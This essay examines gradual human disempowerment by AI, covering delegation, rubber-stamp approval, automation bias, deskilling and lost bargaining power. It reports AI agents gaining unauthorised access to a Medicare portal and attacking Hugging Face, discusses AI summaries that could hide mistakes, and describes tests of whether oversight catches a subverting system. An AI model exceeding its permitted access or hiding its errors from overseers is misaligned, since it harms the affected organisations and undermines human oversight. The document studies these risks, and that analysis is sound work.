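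Businesses that buy AI seem to delegate a lot too. Claims Journal's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that 77 per cent of companies' use of Claude through its programming interface followed patterns of automation, often including "full task delegation". The figure covers only companies that had connected Claude to their own software, so it is weak evidence of how companies in general make decisions.

In Deloitte's 2026 Global Human Capital Trends survey, 60 per cent of executives said they regularly use AI to support their decisions. An executive who asks a chatbot for a second opinion would count, so the figure doesn't mean that 60 per cent hand decisions over to AI. The survey report also describes how some companies divide decisions between people and AI. At the insurer Liberty Mutual, claims adjusters explore scenarios with AI and can override its suggestions. The software company Atlassian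 regularly reconsiders which routine tasks AI should handle and which riskier decisions need a person. Both arrangements leave people with the right to overrule the AI, but Deloitte doesn't report how much authority this gives them in practice.

### Doing tasks and choosing goals

AI can write 80 per cent of a company's code without making 80 per cent of its decisions. Anthropic distinguishes between carrying out a specified task (fixing an export button), finding a way to reach a goal (working out why the network is slow under heavy load) and choosing the goal (deciding what the team should build next quarter). Claude now does much of the first two kinds of work, but Anthropic says large gaps remain in its ability to choose goals. OpenAI likewise found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output, and says people still set research priorities and decide whether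 to scale, pause or deploy systems. If these accounts are right, people at both companies keep most of the effective authority over the direction of research.

Human researchers may not keep their decision-making power for long. In one project, Anthropic gave Claude-powered agents the open problem of whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, while the agents designed every experiment. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

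Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next, using 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and its best model in April 2026 did so 64 per cent. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly, so these results don't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The increase is more informative than either figure, although it comes from only one test with an AI judge.

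Companies are working towards systems that choose goals as well. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's target for March 2028 as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

People also draw the line between a task and a goal in different places. If the water board tells its system to cut leaks at the lowest cost, the board sees the choice of streets as a detail of the task, but that choice is what matters to someone in the east who has had brown water for a year. A board could keep control of its stated goals and still hand over most of the choices that residents care about.

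### Slow adoption and bottlenecks

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that people will lose control in this way. He and Sayash Kapoor developed the view that AI is a "normal technology", one that could matter as much as the industrial revolution but will spread through society as earlier technologies did. He set out this view in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference. He argues that better models lead to products, then to early adoption, and finally to a reorganisation of work that takes decades. For example, factory owners gained little when they only replaced their steam engines with electric generators, and it took 40 years to work out how to rearrange the factory around electric power.

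Firms also adopt AI more slowly when it is unreliable. If a system that is right 70 per cent of the time always succeeds on the same 70 per cent of tasks, a firm can safely delegate those tasks. If it could fail unpredictably on any task, the firm can delegate very little. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

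He also argues that work has bottlenecks. In software, people decide what to build, write the code, test and maintain it, and take responsibility for it. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the work. If AI makes that third ten times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job still takes 70 per cent as long as before. AI as Normal Technology therefore predicts that people will become something like crane operators, who decide where the load goes while the machine lifts it.

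This is a good argument against large growth gaps in the near future, and the table above shows how much difference a small gap makes. It is a less convincing argument that people will keep control permanently, because even a five-point gap would give the delegators half the market in 47 years. People would need to use the time that slow adoption gives them to build institutions that protect their authority.

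The bottlenecks may also move. Anthropic replies that even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, each researcher will direct far more work than before. That might give a researcher more power, or leave her approving work she has no time to understand. AI may also eventually learn to choose good problems, as it has learned to do other things it was once bad at. Narayanan points out that cash machines didn't reduce the number of bank tellers, and there are more radiologists than a decade ago. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people for the complex ones too.

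Narayanan's forecast applies only if there is no sharp break, such as AI systems designing their own successors. He also warns of a "dependence spiral" in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and lose what skill they had. He calls it dystopian for AI systems to own companies and hire and fire people, even if the systems are aligned. He disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mostly about whether competition will force people to accept such a future or politics can prevent it.

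### Resistance

People might also fight back. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that scenarios of gradual loss of control treat society as a passive recipient of AI. In Jedlička's view, these scenarios include feedback that makes the loss worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse it.

Jedlička's main reason is that people act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take over could cause enough protest, regulation or conflict to change how AI develops, long before it is capable of taking over. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

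He cites historical examples of organised resistance, including the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did. The European Union's labour protections and China's tight political control could also lead to different uses of AI from those in the United States, whereas the gradual scenarios describe much the same process everywhere.

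Jedlička is right that the growth model leaves out strikes and elections. A law that applied to every firm in a market could eliminate the growth gap. Individual companies also sometimes take work back from AI. In July 2026, after discovering its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions.

But restrictions can also push activity elsewhere. In August, OpenAI required researchers to run its Astra model in more secure environments. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent the following week, but OpenAI reports that increased use of other models offset about 85 per cent of the fall. Differences between countries' rules could have a similar effect. If one country limits delegation and its trading partners don't, its firms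 face the same growth gap as before, but with foreign competitors.

If people notice the process and try to stop it, Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion. They also expect strikes to lose force once employers can replace strikers with AI. Jedlička suggests that workers and firms whose income depends on AI could form a political bloc to defend it, though he finds it equally plausible that people who lose out will organise against it. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it attacked.

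So resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't ensure that people keep their say in decisions. Jedlička himself thinks events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them. The timing would matter a great deal. In the growth example, people who rebelled after 10 years would face firms with 22 per cent of the market, while those who rebelled after 40 years would face firms with 81 per cent.

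## How a person in charge comes to approve without deciding

People who are losing the power to decide may be slow to notice, because documents still need their signatures. Suppose a water authority's operations director must approve every repair order that an AI system issues. She controls the repairs only if she sees the relevant facts, has time to consider them, can tell a good order from a bad one, and can refuse a bad one without causing a worse problem.

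Any of these can fail while she keeps signing. If the system leaves a burst main off its list, she approves the list without knowing there was a choice. If 240 orders arrive in an eight-hour day, she has two minutes for each. If she knows nothing about pumps, she can study an order all morning without noticing that it names the wrong pump. And if every refusal sends a crew home and she has to justify it in writing, she will sign many orders she has doubts about. In each case, the file still shows that a responsible person approved the work.

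Even a little effort can discourage people from rejecting an AI's suggestion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people working with AI suggestions on an annotation task were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people with monitoring, the role they are worst at.

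### What a sample can catch

A director who can't read every order could read some of them. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is seriously wrong and she reads 100 at random. Her chance of seeing at least one error is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

She would have to read 693 decisions for an even chance of catching an error and 2,302 for a 90 per cent chance. These figures hold only if she recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only one in five, her chance of catching any error in 100 decisions falls to 2 per cent.

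Finding no serious errors in a sample of decisions is only weak evidence that the decisions are sound. Even if 3 per cent of decisions were seriously wrong, about one in twenty random samples of 100 would contain no serious errors. At that rate, a year of 10,000 decisions would include about 300 serious errors.

Sampling is much better at finding common failures than rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) considers AI researchers who approve work they don't understand. If they do this in a quarter of their projects, 17 random checks have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one case. Warning signs can also help by showing where to look. If one picks out a group of repair orders in which one in 100 is seriously wrong, reading 100 of those gives the director a 63 per cent chance of seeing an error. But if the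 system under review chooses the warning signs, they will probably miss mistakes the system itself doesn't detect.

Summaries have the same weakness. It is cheapest to have the system that issued 10,000 orders summarise them too. If only one serious mistake in ten leaves any trace in the system's account of it, the director's chance of finding a mistake by reading 100 accounts falls from 9.5 to 1 per cent. This can happen without any deception, because a system that misreads a pressure gauge will base both the order and the summary on the wrong pressure. A system that deliberately hid its mistakes could make them much harder to find.

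Some AI researchers already rely on accounts like these. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that researchers increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world" and that he barely looks at raw code. This is one person's impression, though he is in a good position to judge.

### Finding out late

Even an accurate report does little to stop something that is already over. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days after the first access (Tom's Hardware, *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*), and the agency's staff saw the message the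 next day.

OpenAI learned of the Medicare access through a review. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the company began this review after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. In its August technical report, OpenAI wrote that it discovered four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible.

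OpenAI's executives had the authority to stop these agents but didn't know there was anything to stop. Two cases can't show how long such delays usually are, because incidents that a company catches within the hour rarely make the news, and undiscovered ones can't be reported.

### When work outgrows review

The best measurements of what happens when AI produces more than people can check come from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 that each engineer would use AI to merge twice as many code changes within a year. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026 to compare each developer's output before and after they started using AI.

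The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then the total volume of changes was 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as much to check.

| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
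| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

For every 100 changes the company used to make, it now made 310. Human reviewers commented on roughly 65 of these, up from 39, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, which could mean that the extra scrutiny had been unnecessary. But the damage may not have shown up yet, since He and colleagues note that their measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. Silent approval doesn't prove carelessness either, because a reviewer may have read every line and had nothing to add. In other settings, people have reviewed AI's work more closely than their colleagues'. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-written code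 than on code written by people.

These reviewers were engineers who could read what they approved. The head of an organisation signs fewer things, but each is larger and harder for her to check, so we can't infer from the study how often she would approve without looking. The study does show that an organisation can meet its chosen target while most of the extra work goes through without a person's comment. The company measured success by the number of merged changes, which did not reveal this.

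### Accepting wrong advice

More time wouldn't solve the whole problem, because people tend to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, which is called automation bias. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a wrong one. Compared with people who had no chatbot, participants were 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

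Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reported that the 359 participants in an experiment followed a chatbot's advice 92.7 per cent of the time when it was correct and 79.8 per cent when it was wrong. The researchers chose at random which answer the chatbot gave, so the results show that it largely determined what people answered. Its users also became more confident, although Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) notes that it was wrong about half the time.

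Suppose the operations director behaved like these participants, and one order in 100 was wrong. Out of 1,000 orders, she would refuse 2 of the 10 bad ones and 72 of the 990 good ones. A colleague reviewing her refusals would find that nearly all were mistakes, and might sensibly advise her to stop refusing. If she did, she would have no influence over the work, and all 10 bad orders would go through.

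Specialists also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the experiment is better evidence that experts can be misled than of how often this happens at work.

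People can also miss what the system has missed. Sánchez describes a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent with the AI. The readers were in a similar position to a director whose list omits the burst main, except that they had the whole image in front of them.

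But people don't always defer. In a trial with 50 doctors, access to the AI model GPT-4 barely changed their scores on difficult diagnoses (76 per cent with it, 74 without), although the model scored 92 per cent alone. The doctors seem to have kept control of their diagnoses and lost some accuracy by doing so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

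Sánchez hypothesises that AI helps people most when they can easily check its output. A radiologist can look again at a spot the system has marked, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes about as much thought as making one. Most of what reaches the head of an organisation is more like the diagnosis, but she also has days to think, advisers to consult and a reputation to protect. None of these experiments shows how much these would help.

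### Handing over personal judgements

Some people are glad to let AI decide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

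A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. They asked whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, whether she was leaving moral judgements to the AI, and whether she was letting it make choices or take actions that ought to express her values. Claude models rated each as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

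Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1 per cent of those about software. The researchers also found signs of actual harm. Users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. Some later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them.

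Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to AI conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. A company that trains its AI to win approval could therefore make the problem worse, although the researchers acknowledge that people may simply have a strong desire to defer.

The study counts a citizen as empowered if she has accurate beliefs and acts on her own values, even if nothing she does affects events, so it doesn't measure effective authority. Programmers delegate a great deal of work to AI but hardly appear in the results, because little of that work involves personal values. The researchers saw single conversations from consumer accounts, so they can't say how a minister or chief executive uses AI, or whether anyone around her would object.

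### Losing the skill to judge

A reviewer who leaves the work to AI for long enough may lose the ability to judge it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of procedures. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they did without AI. As Sánchez notes, a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect could also explain the fall.

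A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before using AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. Inexperienced doctors found such polyps more often while they had the AI, but showed no lasting gain or loss after adjustment for differences between patients.

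The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because the Norwegian results are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points among experienced doctors, and the Polish results with a fall of less than two. Neither study followed anyone for years, and both concern a visual skill that doctors use every working day. A chief executive may decide on a merger only twice in her career and never learn whether the other choice would have been better, so her judgement could decay, or fail to develop, and there would be no figures to compare. Jacob Sherson of Aarhus University said in *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, that loss of skill would be "visible only in hindsight".

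People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at finding faults in code, and they were not much faster on average. This may matter more to an organisation than skills fading among experienced staff, because its future reviewers will come from today's beginners.

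### Remedies and their limits

Making people answer for their accuracy helps somewhat. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Mosier and others found in 1996 that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. In one of the experiments by Shaw and Nave, payment for correct answers and immediate feedback made people overrule bad advice more often, although such advice still lowered their accuracy. But feedback can be slow, and a water board may wait ten years to learn whether it replaced the right pipes. Accountability can also encourage deference, because if the system is usually more accurate than the director, paying her for accuracy rewards her for agreeing with it.

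Practice without AI addresses the loss of skill more directly. The director could write down her own decision before seeing the system's, which reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter version for AI companies. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of research, who would have to explain it without AI doing the analysis for them. If nobody could explain some important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. This gives the auditors real power, but it tests only whether people understand the work. Someone who can explain a pumping schedule may still be unable to run the pumps. Practice also takes time, which rivals may choose not to spend.

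Independent AI reviewers could read everything. If a second system catches 90 per cent of serious errors and is equally likely to catch any of them, a rate of one error in 1,000 falls to one in 10,000. But if both systems share a blind spot that accounts for half of the errors, the rate falls only to about one in 1,800, and a third system with the same blind spot hardly improves it. So the reviewers need different training, and preferably different makers. They may not save people much work, either. The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) did not support the idea that AI review removes the problem of volume. And a reviewing system that reports to the operations department may leave the board as badly informed as before.

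People could also make fewer but larger decisions. If the water board's members have 40 hours a year for this work, they can spend 36 seconds on each of 4,000 decisions or five hours on each of eight. With eight, they could question the engineers, ask for alternatives and change their minds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that people individually approve cases that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people, and supervise the rest more loosely. But small decisions add up, as the choice of streets does under a leak target, and whoever sorts decisions into large and small controls much of the board's agenda.

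### When reading reports is enough

A good company board can have effective authority over a company while making few of its decisions. It meets several times a year and mostly reads reports, but its directors choose the chief executive, approve the budget and reserve the largest decisions for themselves. They also hear from outside auditors, can question staff, and can replace managers whose answers don't satisfy them.

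A report gives people control if it reaches them while they can still change the result, if its facts don't come from the party under review, and if they understand it well enough to object and have the power to enforce their objections. The water board's yearly report fails because it arrives after the crews have filled in the trenches. Quarterly reports would help only if they had the right contents. Average water pressure citywide can look fine while one street has no water. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that people who review only overall performance see harm to individuals late, and that they need a record of actions, not predictions.

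*Cybernetic and Epistemic* also requires an AI agent's output to include the conditions that would reverse its recommendation. For example, a recommendation to start in the centre might hold only as long as the eastern mains lose less than a fifth of their water. A board member who reads this knows which figure to check and can send someone to measure it.

The comparison with a company board is less reassuring if auditors, staff and management all get their facts from the same AI system, because the directors would then have only one source while seeming to have several. They also couldn't easily replace that system, just as the water board couldn't after its last engineer retired.

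A board can test its control before it needs to use it. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues that organisations check whether their oversight would catch an AI system directed to subvert its work. The water board could run a milder test, in which an engineer slips a known mistake into a quarterly report to see whether any member asks about it. Once a year, the members could also reject a plan they would have accepted, ask for a different one, and see whether the crews dig where they asked.

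## How people lose the bargaining power that makes institutions serve them

Most people never sit on a board or sign a repair order. A resident of the city with the water authority influences it in other ways. She votes for the council that oversees it, pays the bills that fund it, and may have neighbours who work there. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the money and the work matter more than people realise, because they give managers a reason to keep residents satisfied even between elections. Their argument makes six claims:

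1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human work and thought.
3. If AI reduces that need, both kinds of influence weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
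5. Economies, states and cultures affect one another, so drift in one can make the others worse.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

Claim 3 is the least obvious. People who are no longer needed clearly lose the influence that came from being needed, but it is harder to see why their votes should count for less. Votes and purchases both depend on people's work. People need an income to buy things, and most of them get it from work. An election changes the government only if officials carry out the new policies and the police and army won't help a loser who refuses to leave. Those officials and soldiers are citizens too, with relatives who voted. If AI systems did their jobs, whether the election took effect would depend on whoever instructed the systems.

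### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the United States economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. So people do most of the work and buy most of the output, which gives firms good reason to make what people want. People can also boycott a company, go on strike or refuse to work for an industry they consider harmful, but strikes and refusals have less force when AI can do the work.

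People may not notice their position getting worse. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which wages rise while AI takes over part of the work, then collapse before it takes over the rest. If that is right, workers could be paid more than ever shortly before their labour loses most of its value.

Under relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose influence. If households doubled their spending while the economy grew tenfold, for example, their share of demand would fall from 70 to 14 per cent, and firms would have much less reason to cater to them.

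In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs in an economy that looks rich by the usual measures. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, which would make necessities more expensive even if entertainment became almost free. Suppose a household earns 100 and spends 30 on necessities. If its income doubles while the price of necessities rises eightfold, it needs 240 and can afford only 200.

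Relative disempowerment becomes absolute only if someone other than ordinary households controls the money that AI businesses spend. That could be a few wealthy owners, or companies that reinvest everything they earn. Kulveit and colleagues add that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. Whether this shift happens therefore depends on property and tax laws, which people could still change if they kept control of the state.

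### The state

A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a financial reason to keep them healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from AI profits, closing a school would cost the treasury little. Luke Drago, who writes about the economics of AI, said on the Limitless Podcast that states and companies have an incentive to care about everyone as long as everyone can contribute economically.

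Governments also need police and soldiers, so they can't too badly mistreat these forces or the population they recruit from. Individual soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could replace many police and soldiers, and could help the government predict and stop a protest before it becomes large enough to matter. Rulers would find this attractive because AI systems, if they worked as intended, wouldn't take bribes, build rival centres of power or object on moral grounds.

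Citizens can use the law to hold the state to its duties, and at present people write, interpret and enforce it. If AI systems took over much of this work, the law might become so complex that nobody could use it without an AI's help. A citizen could have the right to appeal a decision that she can't understand.

In the milder version of this future, crime is low, services run well and elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to interpret existing ones. In the worse version, the state no longer needs its people and treats them as a nuisance or a threat.

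### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a competition among ideas and practices, which spread if people copy them. A good recipe spreads because it feeds people well. A destructive ideology can also spread, for example by playing on fear, but if it ruins the communities that adopt it, it usually disappears with them. This limit exists because ideas depend on people to survive. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another, an idea could survive even if it was disastrous for people.

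"Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, has been cited as an early example of culture that runs without people. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. People found that a few lines of prompting could make unrelated models behave the same way. The example is weak evidence, because the harm was small and people did most of the spreading themselves.

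*Gradual Disempowerment* compares relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them. Under absolute disempowerment, people no longer understand or benefit from the culture around them, and some of it is compelling enough to override their judgement.

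Failure is harder to define in culture than in the economy, because culture shapes what people want. If AI companions and entertainment left people with no interest in politics, a government that ignored them would be giving them what they wanted. But they would still have lost effective authority, since nothing would happen if they changed their minds.

### Repairs that move the problem

These systems can keep one another in check, as when the state regulates companies or public opinion restrains the state. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence travels by the same routes, as when the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking.

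Fixing one problem can also make another worse. Suppose AI does most of the work, and the government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. That makes up for the lost wages, but citizens now depend on the government for income, whereas the government used to depend on them for taxes. A general strike could once have cost the government most of its revenue. Now it would cost the government almost nothing, and the government could threaten to cut the strikers' payments. People would be relying on the state to keep the economy working for them just as they lost one of their means of controlling the state.

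This is a reason not to rely on redistribution alone, but not a good reason to refuse it. AI, not the payments, made the strike harmless, and without the payments citizens would have neither leverage nor income. The power the payments give the government also depends on who owns the source of the money and how easily a minister can stop the payments.

Other remedies have similar drawbacks. A state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they hear. If voters get more direct control over the state, whoever shapes their opinions also gains influence. But resistance could also spread through the same connections, since angry voters can restrain companies and striking workers can bring down governments. Jedlička criticises the gradual scenarios for neglecting such reactions, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate which effect would be larger.

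### What history supports

The argument depends on the assumption that institutions treat people better when the institutions need them. The Black Death is a useful test of this because it made workers scarce across much of Europe in the fourteenth century. England's Parliament tried to hold down wages by law in 1351, but real wages rose over the following century and serfdom faded. In much of eastern Europe, where labour was also scarce, landlords tightened serfdom over the next few centuries.

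Being needed helps people only if they can withhold what others need. An English labourer could often slip away to an employer who paid more. Cotton planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers, but these workers had almost no bargaining power because their owners used violence to stop them from leaving or refusing to work.

The history of schooling is also mixed. Kulveit and colleagues attribute public education partly to the state's need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where investment in education helped turn autocracies into democracies. But one of their sources, Agustina Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), argues that states expanded primary schooling after outbreaks of mass violence to teach obedience. Those states needed their people's cooperation, and they used schools to secure it.

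Security forces can check a ruler's power by refusing to act against protesters, but this check is unreliable. In October 1989, East German forces in Leipzig let a huge demonstration pass, and the regime soon fell. That May, a Chinese general had refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him, and the army attacked in early June.

These cases support a modest version of the premise, that dependence gives people some protection but far from enough. They don't show what happens when dependence disappears, because every state so far has needed at least some of its people. The closest comparisons are states that don't need their citizens' taxes and groups whose work nobody needs.

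### States that live on oil

A rentier state gets much of its income from outside sources such as oil sales, and little from taxing its citizens. People who pay no tax have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends, and the government can use its income to keep the army and the elite loyal. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares the wealth that AI may bring with oil wealth.

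Researchers disagree about whether oil weakens democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that those more dependent on oil were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. He also found tentative evidence for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending reduce the demand for democracy, oil pays for security forces, and oil wealth doesn't move people into jobs that lead them to press for political change.

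Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil countries may differ from others in ways that such comparisons miss. A country with weak institutions might come to depend on oil because few other industries can develop there, and it might have been autocratic even without oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed countries over long periods, some from the nineteenth century, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on resources. They found no such effect, and some of their results linked greater reliance on resources to more democracy.

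Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's effect on democracy had changed over time. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Many governments then took control of that profit, and after that, oil made a transition to democracy less likely.

If Andersen and Ross are right that the harm came when rulers captured the money, it matters a great deal who receives the profits from AI. It also matters when the wealth arrives. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in the North Sea and has remained one, and most of the evidence concerns autocracies that failed to become democratic rather than democracies that collapsed. This is somewhat reassuring for countries that already have strong institutions.

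Every oil state still employs human officials, police and soldiers, but an AI-run state might not, so people could lose much more leverage than they have in any oil state. Some governments could also be left with neither taxpayers nor rents, because an AI company may be able to move its profits abroad, while an oilfield can't be moved.

### Pensioners and children

In many countries the state pays retired people for decades, though they do little paid work. This shows that rights can outlast economic usefulness, at least for part of a population. But pensioners vote in large numbers, and many have savings. Workers also have a personal reason to support pensions, because they have parents and expect to grow old. If AI put everyone in the position of a pensioner, no group of workers would be left with both the power and a personal reason to defend the payments.

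Children are a harder case for the theory, because they have no votes and hardly any money. In early nineteenth-century Britain, many of them worked in mills and mines, and employers often treated them terribly even though they were useful. Over the following decades, their economic usefulness fell, but they gained legal protection and schooling, mostly because adults with power cared about them. So people without bargaining power can be safe if those who have it want to protect them.

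According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, AI researcher Richard Ngo told a workshop in July 2025 that the relationship between parents and children might be a model for living with beings of very different intelligence and power. The comparison is limited because children grow up and take charge of their own lives. Until then, they get protection but little say. People who relied permanently on the kindness of AI systems, or of the systems' owners, might live well, but they couldn't do much if that kindness ended.

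### Competition between states

Rulers who care about their citizens might still treat them badly if a rival state gained an advantage by treating its own citizens badly. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented this argument at the same workshop, based on joint work with Allan Dafoe. According to Schaeffer's notes in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025), MacInnes argued that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes with other societies, and that over time competition selects the institutions that compete best. A technology that looks harmless can therefore reduce welfare if it gives an advantage to states that treat their people worse.

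MacInnes and co-authors argued at length in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024) that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Schaeffer, who attended the talk, couldn't tell whether it was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The general claim needs an account of when treating people well is a disadvantage, since many countries that treat their citizens well have also been strong.

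*Conflict and the Evolution of Societies*, by the economists Levine and Modica, presents a model in which conflict favours societies with the most "free resources", meaning the output left after subsistence, incentives to produce and other claims such as welfare payments. Suppose a state produces 100 and its people receive 60, which leaves 40 for armies and other uses. If it gave them only 30, they might work so much less that output fell to 60, leaving 30 and making the state weaker than a rival that still gave its people 60. But if AI did the work, output would stay at 100 after the cut, and the state would have 70 to spend against its rival's 40.

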